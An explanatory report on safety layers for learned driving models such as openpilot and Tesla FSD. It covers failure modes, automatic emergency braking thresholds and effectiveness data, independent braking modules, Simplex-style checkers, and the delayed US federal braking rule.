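# Layered safety interventions for learned driving models: automatic emergency braking, independent monitors and driver checks

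## How learned driving models fail and what a safety layer can do

A learned driving model is a trained neural network whose output wholly or largely determines how a car steers, accelerates and brakes. Many of these networks learn to imitate recorded human driving. Learned driving models usually drive well, but they occasionally miss a stopped car or misread a bend, and some of those errors end in a crash unless something else intervenes.

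A safety layer is any mechanism, human or technical, meant to prevent a crash after the model has erred. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without driver input when it predicts an imminent collision. An independent braking module also brakes, but its sensing and decisions do not rely on the learned driving model. A driver-attention check estimates whether the driver is supervising, and warns or intervenes if not. A model monitor is software that estimates, while the car is moving, whether the model's inputs or outputs are trustworthy.

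### From camera image to steering command

openpilot is a convenient example of a learned driving model, because its maker, the company comma.ai, publishes the code and describes the training. An owner fits a small device with cameras and connects it to the car's own electronics. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, put its reach at more than 300 car models and over 10,000 users.

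Conventional self-driving software divides the work into stages. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on learned driving, lists them as perception (what is around the car), prediction (where those objects will move next), planning (which path and speed to take) and control (how far to turn the wheel and press the pedals). Engineers write the planning rules by hand. An end-to-end system instead uses one network trained to do perception and planning together.

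openpilot comes close to the end-to-end design. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe two networks in series. The first takes images from a wide and a narrow camera and predicts lane lines, road edges, the position of the car ahead (the "lead car") and the path its own car will follow. The second, much smaller, takes the first network's internal features over the last two seconds and outputs a desired acceleration and a desired curvature. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so a bend with a radius of 500 m has a curvature of 0.002 per meter. The lane lines appear on the driver's screen, but the steering never uses them. An engineer who wants to know why the car drifted therefore has no list of detected lane lines from which the steering followed.

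Speed control varies more by mode and by car. In openpilot's "Chill" mode, a hand-written rule still sets the speed from the network's estimate of the lead car, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.10*. "Experimental" mode uses the learned acceleration directly. As comma.ai's page *What is openpilot?* explains, openpilot replaces the factory cruise control as well as the lane centering on some cars. On the others, the factory system still controls speed.

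Safety depends heavily on that lead-car estimate. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained openpilot to follow a route and ran it through 433 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. About 15 scenes ended in a front collision that was the car's fault when a rule limited speed according to the lead-car estimate, compared with 76 without the rule.

### Who is the last resort

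The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver must supervise at all times. openpilot is a Level 2 system, and so is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), despite the name. The driver is the last safeguard and stays legally responsible for the car. comma.ai, which develops openpilot, calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" on its *Safety* page, and the technical layers exist for that reason.

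In driverless operation, nobody in the car is responsible for intervening to prevent a crash. Other road users may still swerve or speed up out of the way, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) note in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that their ability to avert the crash is often limited. The last resort is the automation, including whatever braking layers and monitors the manufacturer has built in. Driver-attention checks don't apply because there is no driver to monitor.

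Far more cars on the road have Level 2 systems. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes a short summary whenever its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) opens a file. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on a complaint about speeding in school zones estimates the number of Tesla robotaxis at 1,000. The estimate for Teslas equipped with FSD was about 2.88 million a year earlier. Some companies also use an intermediate arrangement, in which an automated driving system drives and a paid operator supervises from the driver's seat.

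### The main failures

A driving model's output affects its next input, unlike the output of a network that labels photographs. A slightly wrong steering command puts the car in a slightly wrong place, and the next image is taken from there. Goff and colleagues explain that these small errors can add up until the car is in a situation that never occurred in the training data.

Most of the documented cases below come from two NHTSA investigations. One of them, PE26003, was opened on May 6, 2026, and concerns Avride, which has an estimated 200 automated cars, some of them carrying passengers for Uber. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) for the investigation covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. An operator was in the driver's seat in every crash. After reviewing video of each crash, the agency described possible "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

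The other, PE25012, concerns traffic violations by Teslas running FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (October 7, 2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The agency does not trace a crash to a particular component in either file, so the cases show what the cars did but not which output was wrong.

*A stationary vehicle goes undetected.* Avride's cars failed to slow or stop for slow-moving and stopped vehicles in their lane, and also struck stationary objects that partly blocked it. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that cars using openpilot also crashed into stopped vehicles. According to the *openpilot 0.10* notes, comma.ai had been excluding 78% of low-speed frames from training for the lead-car output, and that release cut the share to 52%. The exclusion may have contributed to the crashes by giving the network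 fewer chances to learn what a stopped car looks like.

*The distance is wrong.* The network detects the car ahead but misjudges how far away it is. The clearest example comes from experiments showing that a printed pattern on the back of a vehicle can distort the estimate. Chen and colleagues took error sizes from that work for their simulations, using 10 m when the true gap was under 80 m, rising to 38 m when it was under 20 m.

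*The curvature is wrong.* The car steers along a bend that doesn't exist or fails to follow a real one. Some of the FSD reports describe cars crossing double-yellow lines while going straight, which fits this pattern, but choosing the wrong lane would look the same to an observer.

*The camera input is degraded.* Tesla's manual (*Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*) warns that features may not work as intended in conditions such as heavy rain, snow, poorly lit roads and bright light. If something blocks or blinds a camera, the car displays a message and the features may become unavailable, which acts as a simple model monitor. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas with FSD after four crashes in poor visibility, according to a Xinhua report carried in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

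*The car makes an unsafe lane change.* Avride's cars moved into the path of vehicles alongside them, or directly into those vehicles. Complaints about FSD more often involved moves into oncoming lanes. Eighteen complaints, two crash reports and two media reports describe cars that entered opposing lanes, crossed the center line or tried to turn the wrong way up a road. Some of these maneuvers gave the driver little notice. A focus of NHTSA's investigation was whether such sudden commands leave a driver any chance to supervise.

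The FSD file also includes six crash reports in which a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles, in some cases after first coming to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error. A safety layer that detects objects in the lane ahead has nothing to react to until the cross traffic arrives.

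It is hard to establish from crash files how common each failure is, but a simulator test by Gao and colleagues gives one indication. The openpilot model as shipped failed 247 of the 433 scenes. It left the road or the route in 132 and hit something in front in 38, while the other 77 were side contacts and unclassified endings. The test is somewhat unfair to openpilot, which accepts no route and cannot turn at intersections. After the researchers added a route input and trained the model on human driving logs, the failures fell to 91, but the ratio of departures to frontal collisions hardly changed, at 56 to 15. Four other research models also showed a similar excess of departures. The simulated traffic replayed recorded movements and could not react, and no human was there to take over, so these results show how the model fails on its own and do not predict crashes.

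### One failure, second by second

Time to collision is the distance to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 20 m that closes at 10 m/s gives 2 seconds. If the network overestimates that gap by 38 m, the result is 5.8 seconds, and a braking function that uses the network's figure will delay braking. The calculation treats both vehicles' speeds as constant, so it overestimates the time left when the car in front is braking.

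Czarnecki and Kuwajima use an example to show how a perception error can lead to a crash. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) toward a vehicle standing 117.5 m ahead. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² would stop it 5 m short. They then interrupt the braking and let the car speed up again, as happens when a detector misses the vehicle in a run of camera frames. If the interruptions total less than about 1.97 seconds, the car can still avoid a crash by braking harder afterwards, so a few missed frames do no harm. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment causes an impact at 6 m/s. Beyond 3.57 seconds, the impact speed can exceed 10.3 m/s, which falls in the most severe of four injury classes.

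That result assumes the brakes deliver 8 m/s² once detection returns. According to Chen and colleagues, openpilot's fixed limits on the model's commands allow about 3.5 m/s². From 15 m/s, a car needs 14 m to stop at the higher rate and 32 m at the lower one.

Suppose the network never detects the standing vehicle. Its lead-car output shows an empty lane, the speed command stays at 15 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 15 m every second. The table covers the time up to the impact. It assumes that the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the average that Chen and colleagues use, and that both the driver and the automatic system brake fully, at 8 m/s².

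| Time | Gap | Time to collision | State of the failure | Layers that can still prevent the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 117.5 m | 7.8 s | The network misses the vehicle; the command to slow down never comes | Model monitor, attentive driver, independent braking module, AEB |
| 4.4 s | 51.6 m | 3.4 s | Last moment for a driver to notice and still stop | Independent braking module, AEB; a driver only by reacting at once |
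| 6.9 s | 14.1 m | 0.9 s | Last moment for full braking | Independent braking module or AEB, by braking at once |
| 7.8 s | 0 m | 0 s | Impact at 15 m/s | None |

A model monitor can act earliest because it checks the images or outputs for signs of trouble and doesn't need to wait until the gap is short. If it only alerts the driver, however, the driver's 4.4-second deadline still applies. The driver-attention check acts before the first event in the table. It cannot stop the car for a missed vehicle, but it can make the driver more likely to be watching the road when the miss occurs. AEB can act latest, but whether it acts at all depends on the source of its data. In some cars, AEB relies on the same network predictions as the driving function, so in this example it would also miss the vehicle. An independent braking module does not rely on those predictions.

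A wrong curvature can take a car out of its lane in less than two seconds. Suppose a car is traveling on a straight road at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when its network suddenly outputs a curvature of 0.001 per meter, a bend with a radius of one kilometer. The car drifts sideways by roughly half the curvature times the square of the distance traveled, which is 0.3 m after one second and 1.25 m after two. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m on each side, so it reaches the edge of the lane in 1.7 seconds. A driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds would respond too late to keep it in the lane. If nothing is ahead of the car, a braking layer also has no time to collision to compute.

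### Counting what a layer prevents

A demand is a hazardous situation that will end in a crash unless a safety layer acts. Coverage is the share of demands in which a layer prevents the crash. The crashes that remain give the residual crash rate:

residual crash rate = demand rate × (1 − coverage)

If a driving model produces 10 demands per million kilometers and the safety layer has 80% coverage, 2 crashes per million kilometers remain. Raising coverage by ten percentage points, to 90%, halves that to 1.

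An investigator cannot work out from the crash files alone how often the model erred or how well the layers worked. Each of Avride's 16 crashes was a demand that got past the operator, and any that operators caught in time may have left no crash report. Neither NHTSA summary gives the distance driven.

A safety layer can also cause crashes through false activations, which are interventions when no crash was about to happen. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list unintended hard braking as a hazard because the vehicle behind may run into the car. Suppose the layer in the example also brakes hard without cause 5 times per million kilometers, and one time in ten another vehicle hits the car from behind. That adds 0.5 crashes per million kilometers, raising the total from 2 to 2.5. Designers can usually raise coverage by making a layer brake sooner or on weaker evidence, but this also tends to produce more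 false activations. This is why AEB does not brake until late in the table above.

A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which demands it was measured on. A brake that prevented every front collision would have prevented failure in only 38 of the 247 scenes that the shipped openpilot model failed in the simulator. Its coverage would be 15% of all failures but 100% of front collisions. Coverage also doesn't measure severity. A layer that cuts an impact from 15 m/s to 6 m/s adds nothing to coverage because the crash still happens, but on Czarnecki and Kuwajima's scale it lowers the occupants' injuries from the worst class to the second mildest.

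## Automatic emergency braking: when it triggers and how many crashes it prevents

AEB is the safety layer that most new cars already have. In 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by auto insurers, got 20 automakers to promise to put it on at least 95% of their cars, SUVs, vans and pickups. The automakers met the final target, which added the heaviest pickups and vans, in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Millions of cars with and without AEB have since crashed, so researchers can estimate how many collisions it prevents. But a person was driving most of those cars, and a learned driving model makes different mistakes.

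### From detection to release

AEB uses sensors to detect objects ahead. Radar measures an object's distance and closing speed directly from the echo. A camera is better at showing what the object is, but software has to estimate the distance from the image. Many cars combine the two, and some rely on cameras alone. The software that recognizes vehicles in the image is usually a neural network, so AEB can make the same kinds of perception error as a learned driving model.

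The system then tracks each object from one sensor reading to the next to determine how it is moving and whether it lies on the car's predicted path. Tracking also filters out detections that last only an instant, but the extra checking delays braking. A car at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) travels 4.5 m during a 0.2-second delay.

For each object in the path, the system computes the time to collision and compares it with a series of thresholds. One threshold triggers the forward collision warning, an alert to the driver, and others trigger increasingly hard braking. Manufacturers rarely publish their thresholds, but Chen and colleagues give a set for the AEB in their openpilot simulations, which they based on existing guidelines and regulations:

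- Warning: time to collision below 2.5 seconds + v/a
- 90% braking: time to collision below v/3.8
- 95% braking: time to collision below v/5.8
- Full braking: time to collision below v/9.8

Here v is the car's own speed in m/s, 2.5 seconds is the driver's reaction time, and a is the deceleration expected when the driver brakes. The numbers 3.8, 5.8 and 9.8 are also decelerations, in m/s². A car that brakes at 9.8 m/s², about the most ordinary tires can achieve on dry asphalt, takes v/9.8 seconds to stop.

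### A stopped car at 50 mph

Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 50 mph. The table shows where each braking stage begins and the car's braking distance at the deceleration in that stage's formula.

| Stage | Time to collision | Gap at which the stage begins | Stopping distance at the formula's deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% braking | 5.9 s | 131 m | 66 m at 3.8 m/s² |
| 95% braking | 3.9 s | 86 m | 43 m at 5.8 m/s² |
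| Full braking | 2.3 s | 51 m | 25.5 m at 9.8 m/s² |

Each gap is twice the stopping distance beside it, because time to collision assumes the car keeps its speed. A car that brakes steadily to a halt averages half its initial speed, so it covers half the distance in the same time. At the full-braking threshold, this leaves 25.5 m to spare, or 1.1 seconds of travel at 50 mph, which can make up for a late detection or the time brake pressure takes to build.

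The warning comes before the braking only if 2.5 + 22.4/a is more than 5.9 seconds, which requires a to be below about 6.6 m/s². Chen and colleagues do not report the value of a they used. At 5 m/s², the warning threshold is 7.0 seconds, so the driver hears the alert 1.1 seconds before the brakes come on. At 8 m/s², the threshold is 5.3 seconds, so the brakes come on before the alert. If a is above 3.8 m/s², the simulated AEB intervenes before an average driver, who takes 2.5 seconds to react, could have responded to the warning.

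These thresholds would cause frequent needless braking on a real road. If full braking means 9.8 m/s², the 90% stage would stop the car in about 28 m, more than 100 m short of the obstacle. The formulas also use the car's own speed instead of the closing speed, so they trigger too much braking behind moving traffic. Suppose a car at 50 mph is 23 m behind another and closing at 4 m/s. The time to collision is 5.75 seconds, which triggers 90% braking, although a deceleration of 0.35 m/s² would be enough to match the other car's speed. Chen and colleagues' six scenarios specify no car following behind, so braking early does little harm in their results. A production system has to brake later and would probably prevent fewer crashes than the simulated one.

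Finally, the system needs a rule for when to release the brakes. The published formulas contain no separate release rule, and a system that relied on them alone would release the brakes far too soon. After one second of 90% braking from 131 m, the car has slowed to 13.5 m/s with about 113 m left. The time to collision has risen to 8.4 seconds, well above the new threshold of 3.6 seconds. Production systems commonly keep braking until the car has stopped or is no longer closing on the object, or until the driver overrides them. Release matters more when a learned driving model is in control, because a model that still doesn't detect the obstacle may accelerate again, while a driver who has just felt the car brake hard will usually keep a foot on the brake.

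### Why AEB holds back

Designers accept some missed crashes to avoid false activations, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a driver would rear-end another car once every 500,000 km and passes five stationary objects near the car's path every kilometer. The system then assesses 2.5 million harmless objects for every real emergency. Even if it misjudges only one in a million, it brakes falsely 2.5 times for each crash it could prevent.

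Radar has trouble telling stopped vehicles from harmless stationary objects. Bridges, overhead signs and metal plates in the road all approach at the car's own speed, as a stopped vehicle does, and a radar that measures height poorly cannot easily tell an overhead sign from a stopped truck. Many systems therefore ignore stationary radar echoes or wait for the camera to confirm them before braking hard. This can make emergency braking a weaker backup for learned driving models, since stopped vehicles are among the things those models are known to miss.

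High speed makes the decision harder because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 9.8 m/s², a car needs 6.4 m to stop from 25 mph and 39 m from 62 mph, so AEB must recognize the obstacle from six times as far away. At high speed, a driver may also still be able to steer around the obstacle when it is too late to stop. Moving 2 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds at any speed, while the last moment for braking comes 1.1 seconds before impact at 50 mph and 1.8 seconds before impact at 80 mph. An AEB system that brakes early enough to stop at those speeds will sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes. Some manufacturers therefore limit AEB to lower speeds or design it to reduce the impact speed rather than prevent the crash.

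Many systems also cancel or delay braking when the driver presses hard on the accelerator or turns the wheel sharply, since either action suggests that the driver has noticed the hazard and chosen how to avoid it.

NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) summarizes investigation EA25006 into false activations in an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star heavy trucks that Daimler Truck built for model years 2017 to 2022. Drivers reported sudden braking with nothing apparent in front of them. The agency counted 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler responded that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph.

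The 24 crashes are 7% of the reports, but the share of all false activations that end in a crash is probably much lower, because drivers are more likely to report braking that led to one. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, while a competing system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate on the same truck models. False activations therefore depend partly on the system's design. A system could get a lower rate by braking less readily, and the summary doesn't show whether OnGuard also prevents fewer crashes.

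### What crash records show

The estimates based on the most data come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which automakers and NHTSA pool their data and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation analyzes it. For the PARTS study *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), nine automakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these with police crash reports from 16 states and identified 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes.

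The researchers did not know how far each car had been driven, so they could not compute crashes per kilometer. Instead, they used quasi-induced exposure, which compares how often cars run into the vehicle ahead, which AEB should prevent, with how often they are hit from behind, which AEB should not affect. They used the number of hits from behind to estimate how much the cars were on the road. If cars without AEB strike 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with AEB strike 50, the estimated reduction is 50%. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather and speed limit. They subtracted a separate correction for model years from 2020 on, because almost all the newest cars have AEB and newer cars crash less anyway.

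| Front-to-rear crashes counted | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The injury rows include some of the benefit that coverage leaves out. If AEB slows a car enough to turn a fatal crash into a minor one, the crash is not counted in the bottom row, although it still happened. Even so, the reduction is smallest for the worst crashes, perhaps because more of them happen at speeds from which AEB cannot stop the car. The reduction for all crashes rose from 45.5% in model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% in 2021 to 2023, as systems improved.

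For pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the reduction was only 8.5%. This is partly because the study counted every collision that caused at least a possible injury, so a crash still counted if braking slowed the car but the pedestrian was hurt. People on foot can also step into the road with little warning, and many of these collisions happen in the dark. For deaths and serious injuries, the estimated reduction was 10.0%, but there were too few cases to rule out no effect.

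The narrow confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in the method. If false activations cause other drivers to run into the back of cars with AEB, these comparison crashes become more common and AEB looks more effective than it is. If AEB increased these crashes by 5%, the true reduction would be about 47% instead of 49%. PARTS defends the comparison by citing studies that checked it against distance driven. Careful drivers may also have been more likely to buy AEB when it was optional, and the adjustments would remove only part of that difference.

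Other estimates are broadly similar. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) also put the reduction at 49%, but it used the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also found that among vehicles with AEB, lighter ones had fewer front-to-rear crashes, by about 4% per 1,000 pounds (450 kg). F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* describes an IIHS study in which pickups with AEB had a 43% lower rear-end crash rate, based on police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020. Reductions in insurance claims are smaller. PARTS cites studies in which some driver-assistance features reduced bodily injury liability claims by up to 24%, but such claims also arise from crashes that AEB isn't designed to prevent.

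### Whether the estimates apply to a learned driving model

Treating 49% as AEB's coverage and halving a learned driving model's estimated crash rate would be correct only if the model's errors resembled the human errors in the crash records in several respects.

The most obvious difference is in the type of crash. The 49% applies to cars that run into the vehicle in front. PARTS found that lane-departure warning combined with lane-keeping assistance prevented only 5.3% of single-vehicle crashes in which a car left the road. In Gao and colleagues' simulator test, only 38 of the shipped openpilot model's 247 failures were frontal collisions. If AEB prevented 49% of those collisions and nothing else, it would prevent about 19 of the 247 failures, or 8%.

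Even for frontal collisions, the estimate assumes that AEB still works when the driver has failed. This is usually true for human drivers. Looking at a phone can make a driver miss a stopped car, but it doesn't affect the radar or camera in the driver's own car. A learned driving model tends to fail because of something in the scene, such as glare or an oddly shaped vehicle, which can defeat the AEB camera too. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, how much AEB helped against a corrupted distance estimate depended heavily on whether it had a separate data source. The assumption that AEB still works is the most doubtful one for cars in which AEB and the driving model share sensors or software.

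AEB must also be switched on. PARTS recorded only whether the factory had installed it, so the 49% figure includes cars whose owners had turned it off. If one car in ten had it off, the reduction with AEB active would be closer to 55%. With a learned driving model, the 49% can instead overstate the reduction, because some cars disable AEB entirely when driver assistance is active, as Chen and colleagues note.

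Every car with AEB in the PARTS data also had forward collision warning, so some of the 49% came from drivers who braked in response to the alert before AEB acted. PARTS did not estimate the two effects separately because too few newer cars had the warning alone. In a Level 2 car, the driver may respond more slowly after a long stretch of supervising, and a driverless car has no driver to warn.

The emergencies left for AEB could be harder or easier with a learned driving model than with a human driver. They may be harder because the model handles most ordinary braking behind other cars without trouble. A distracted person also often looks up and brakes late, which lowers the speed AEB has to deal with, whereas a model that never detects the obstacle doesn't brake at all. But a model can keep a steadier following distance than many people do, which gives AEB more time.

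Crash records that included whether the automation was engaged could settle much of this, but the PARTS data lack that information. Tesla, whose FSD is the most widely installed of the learned driving models described here, also does not contribute data to PARTS. For now, 49% is a reasonable guess only for frontal collisions in a car whose AEB is active and has its own sensors. It is probably too high if the AEB shares the driving model's perception.

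### Results on the test track

Track tests show which situations AEB can handle, but not how often those situations occur. In *Braking Bad Automatic Emergency Braking Absent When You Need It Most* (2022), by the American motoring club AAA, cars that approached a stationary vehicle at 30 mph avoided it in 17 of 20 runs. AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024) reported that 2024 models avoided every forward collision at up to 35 mph, compared with 51% for models from 2017 and 2018.

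An AEB system can score perfectly on the track and still reduce crashes on the road by about half. Track tests use a clearly visible target and known speeds, while the crash records include rain, darkness, faster roads and cars whose AEB was off.

Intersections are still difficult for AEB. *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (Automotive Fleet, 2026) reports AAA's tests of four 2026 models with AEB designed for intersections. All four avoided a crash in the standardized left-turn tests, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. Four cars are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole market, but the results suggest that passing the standardized test does not guarantee protection in a slightly different maneuver.

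This maneuver is hard for AEB because there is too little time to stop. If an oncoming car turns across the lane one second before impact, a car at 50 mph has 22 m left and needs 25.5 m to stop. AEB would have to predict the turn before the other car entered the lane, and a system that did so too readily would brake for cars that were only waiting to turn. According to AAA, T-bone crashes and left turns in front of oncoming vehicles accounted for 39.2% of deaths in a large group of two-car crashes from 2016 to 2020. These crashes also matter for learned driving models, because several of the FSD crash reports involve Teslas that entered intersections against a red light.

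Automatic emergency braking also works less well at high speed, in the dark and on heavier vehicles. NHTSA has run preliminary tests of 2025 models for its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which rates new cars for buyers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but gives no pass rates. Claims Journal's *Cargo Vans, Work Pickups Struggled in IIHS Crash Avoidance Tests* (2026) reports that cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups did worse than passenger vehicles in IIHS tests, and that many were rated marginal or poor.

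### The federal standard and its delay

The voluntary commitment that made AEB common required little braking. According to IIHS, the manufacturer's system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could pass by slowing from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the target. Since 2024, IIHS has used a harder test with higher speeds and targets that include a motorcycle and a semitrailer, but automakers are not legally required to pass it.

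Congress ordered a binding standard in November 2021. The law covers all new passenger vehicles for sale in the United States and requires both a warning and automatic braking if the driver fails to act, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA issued the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, in May 2024. It requires systems that can prevent collisions with other vehicles at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. AEB must also activate at higher speeds, where it may only soften the impact. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives the upper speed limits for activation as 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians.

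In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents automakers and suppliers, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. Consumer Reports called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*. The Trump administration then froze the rule, and by April 2026 the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, described automakers as "in limbo" over whether it would take effect and in what form. NHTSA (2025) also postponed by one year its updated NCAP tests for AEB and pedestrian AEB, which were due to begin with model year 2026.

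On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major automakers from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and the agency cited its preliminary tests of 2025 models as evidence. It also asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. The proposal would also add a procedure to check that AEB can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver.

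Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organizations and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It pointed out that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that about 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also found the delay hard to reconcile with the government's effort to deploy autonomous vehicles faster, since they also depend on automatic braking.

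The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a car can have AEB and still fall far short of the new standard. NHTSA's case is also incomplete, because its announcement doesn't show how far the 2025 models fell short or how often they braked falsely. The rule covers only light vehicles, so it doesn't apply to the heavy trucks in NHTSA's false-braking investigation. AAA's results at 35 mph and IIHS's observation that manufacturers responded to its harder test give reason to be less pessimistic than the agency, but neither shows that cars can meet the standard at 62 mph or in the dark.

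Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety cites NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save hundreds of lives and prevent thousands of injuries a year. Some of that benefit would remain despite the delay, since most new cars will have some AEB anyway, but cars sold in the two extra years will stay in use long after 2031. Until the rule takes effect, an automaker can sell a car with a learned driving model whose AEB has never met a federal performance requirement.

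## Independent braking modules and command limits

Emergency braking helps a learned driving model most when whatever misled the model does not also affect the braking system. Independent braking modules are meant to provide this separation, but most real designs are only partly independent. A module may have its own radar but share the model's computer, or it may run different software on the same camera images.

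### Degrees of independence

Five parts of a braking module can be separate from the driving model, and each protects against different failures.

| Separate part | Failure it protects against | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Glare, dirt or a blocked lens on the model's camera | Weather that degrades both sensors; weaknesses of the second sensor |
| Computer | A crashed program, an overheated chip or a power failure | A mistake that the same software would repeat on any computer |
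| Algorithm | An object that the model's network fails to recognize | An object that doesn't show up in the shared sensor data |
| Training data | A gap in the model's training data, such as too few stopped cars | A situation too rare to appear in either dataset |
| Path to the brakes | A lost, delayed or capped braking command | Worn brakes or an icy road |

A second computer offers the least protection against a learned model's mistakes. If two computers run the same network on the same images and one misses a stopped car, the other misses it too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety architectures for autonomous machines, explains that copies of a component share its design faults, which are common in learned software. Using different algorithms or different kinds of sensors reduces the overlap in faults.

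A different algorithm can also solve an easier problem. A camera network usually has to learn what vehicles look like before it can detect one. A geometric method can use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to detect a solid object in the lane, whether it is a car or an overturned trailer. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) gave the safety monitor in their simulated car its own lidar for this purpose.

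Separate training data matters when the braking module also uses a neural network. comma.ai left out most low-speed frames when it trained openpilot's lead-car output. A second network trained on the same selection of frames would probably have the same trouble with stopped cars.

Two channels drawn as separate boxes in a diagram may still fail together. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what engineers have to examine, including shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory.

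The weakest arrangement is an AEB system that relies on the learned model's distance estimate. If such a system brakes at 9.8 m/s² at the last moment that still avoids a crash, a vehicle travelling at 50 mph starts braking 25.5 m from a stopped car. If the model overestimates the gap by 10 m, the vehicle starts braking at 15.5 m and hits the stopped car at 14 m/s (31 mph). If the model doesn't detect the stopped car, the AEB system never brakes. An AEB system with its own radar would still brake at 25.5 m in both cases, provided the radar detected the car.

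Braking earlier compensates for some of the error in estimated distance, but it doesn't help when a car goes undetected. The cautious thresholds that Chen and colleagues simulated start full braking at 51 m, so overestimating the distance by 10 m would still leave room to stop.

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that shares the model's perception can still catch planning errors. In openpilot, one network estimates the distance to the lead car and another outputs the desired acceleration. If the distance estimate is right but the desired acceleration is wrong, AEB can use the estimate to stop the car.

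### One controller drives and another checks

Many designs follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed to safely test new controllers on equipment whose failure could be dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine but offers no guarantee of safety, while a simpler, safe controller can handle dangerous situations. A safety monitor determines which controller is in control.

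In the closely related doer/checker design, the doer proposes a plan, such as a path and speed for the next few seconds, and the checker approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the car follows a fallback plan, usually braking. Engineers call the choice between conflicting commands arbitration.

The checker can be much simpler than the doer. The doer has to find a good plan among many combinations of lane, speed and timing, while the checker only has to compute where the car would be at each moment of one plan and test whether it would overlap with an obstacle. Engineers can test that program much more thoroughly than a large neural network. But the checker needs the obstacles' positions, and if it gets them from the doer, it will approve a plan that goes through a car the doer failed to detect.

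*Certifiable State Integrity* also requires that the switch to the fallback happen early enough and that the fallback be able to keep the vehicle safe from then on. If a checker vetoes a plan when the vehicle is travelling at 50 mph and is 20 m from a stopped car, it has detected the danger correctly, but the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can switch back to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. A car that has stopped for a truck may meet that condition even though the driving model still doesn't detect the truck. If the monitor checks every new plan, it will again reject any plan to drive into the truck.

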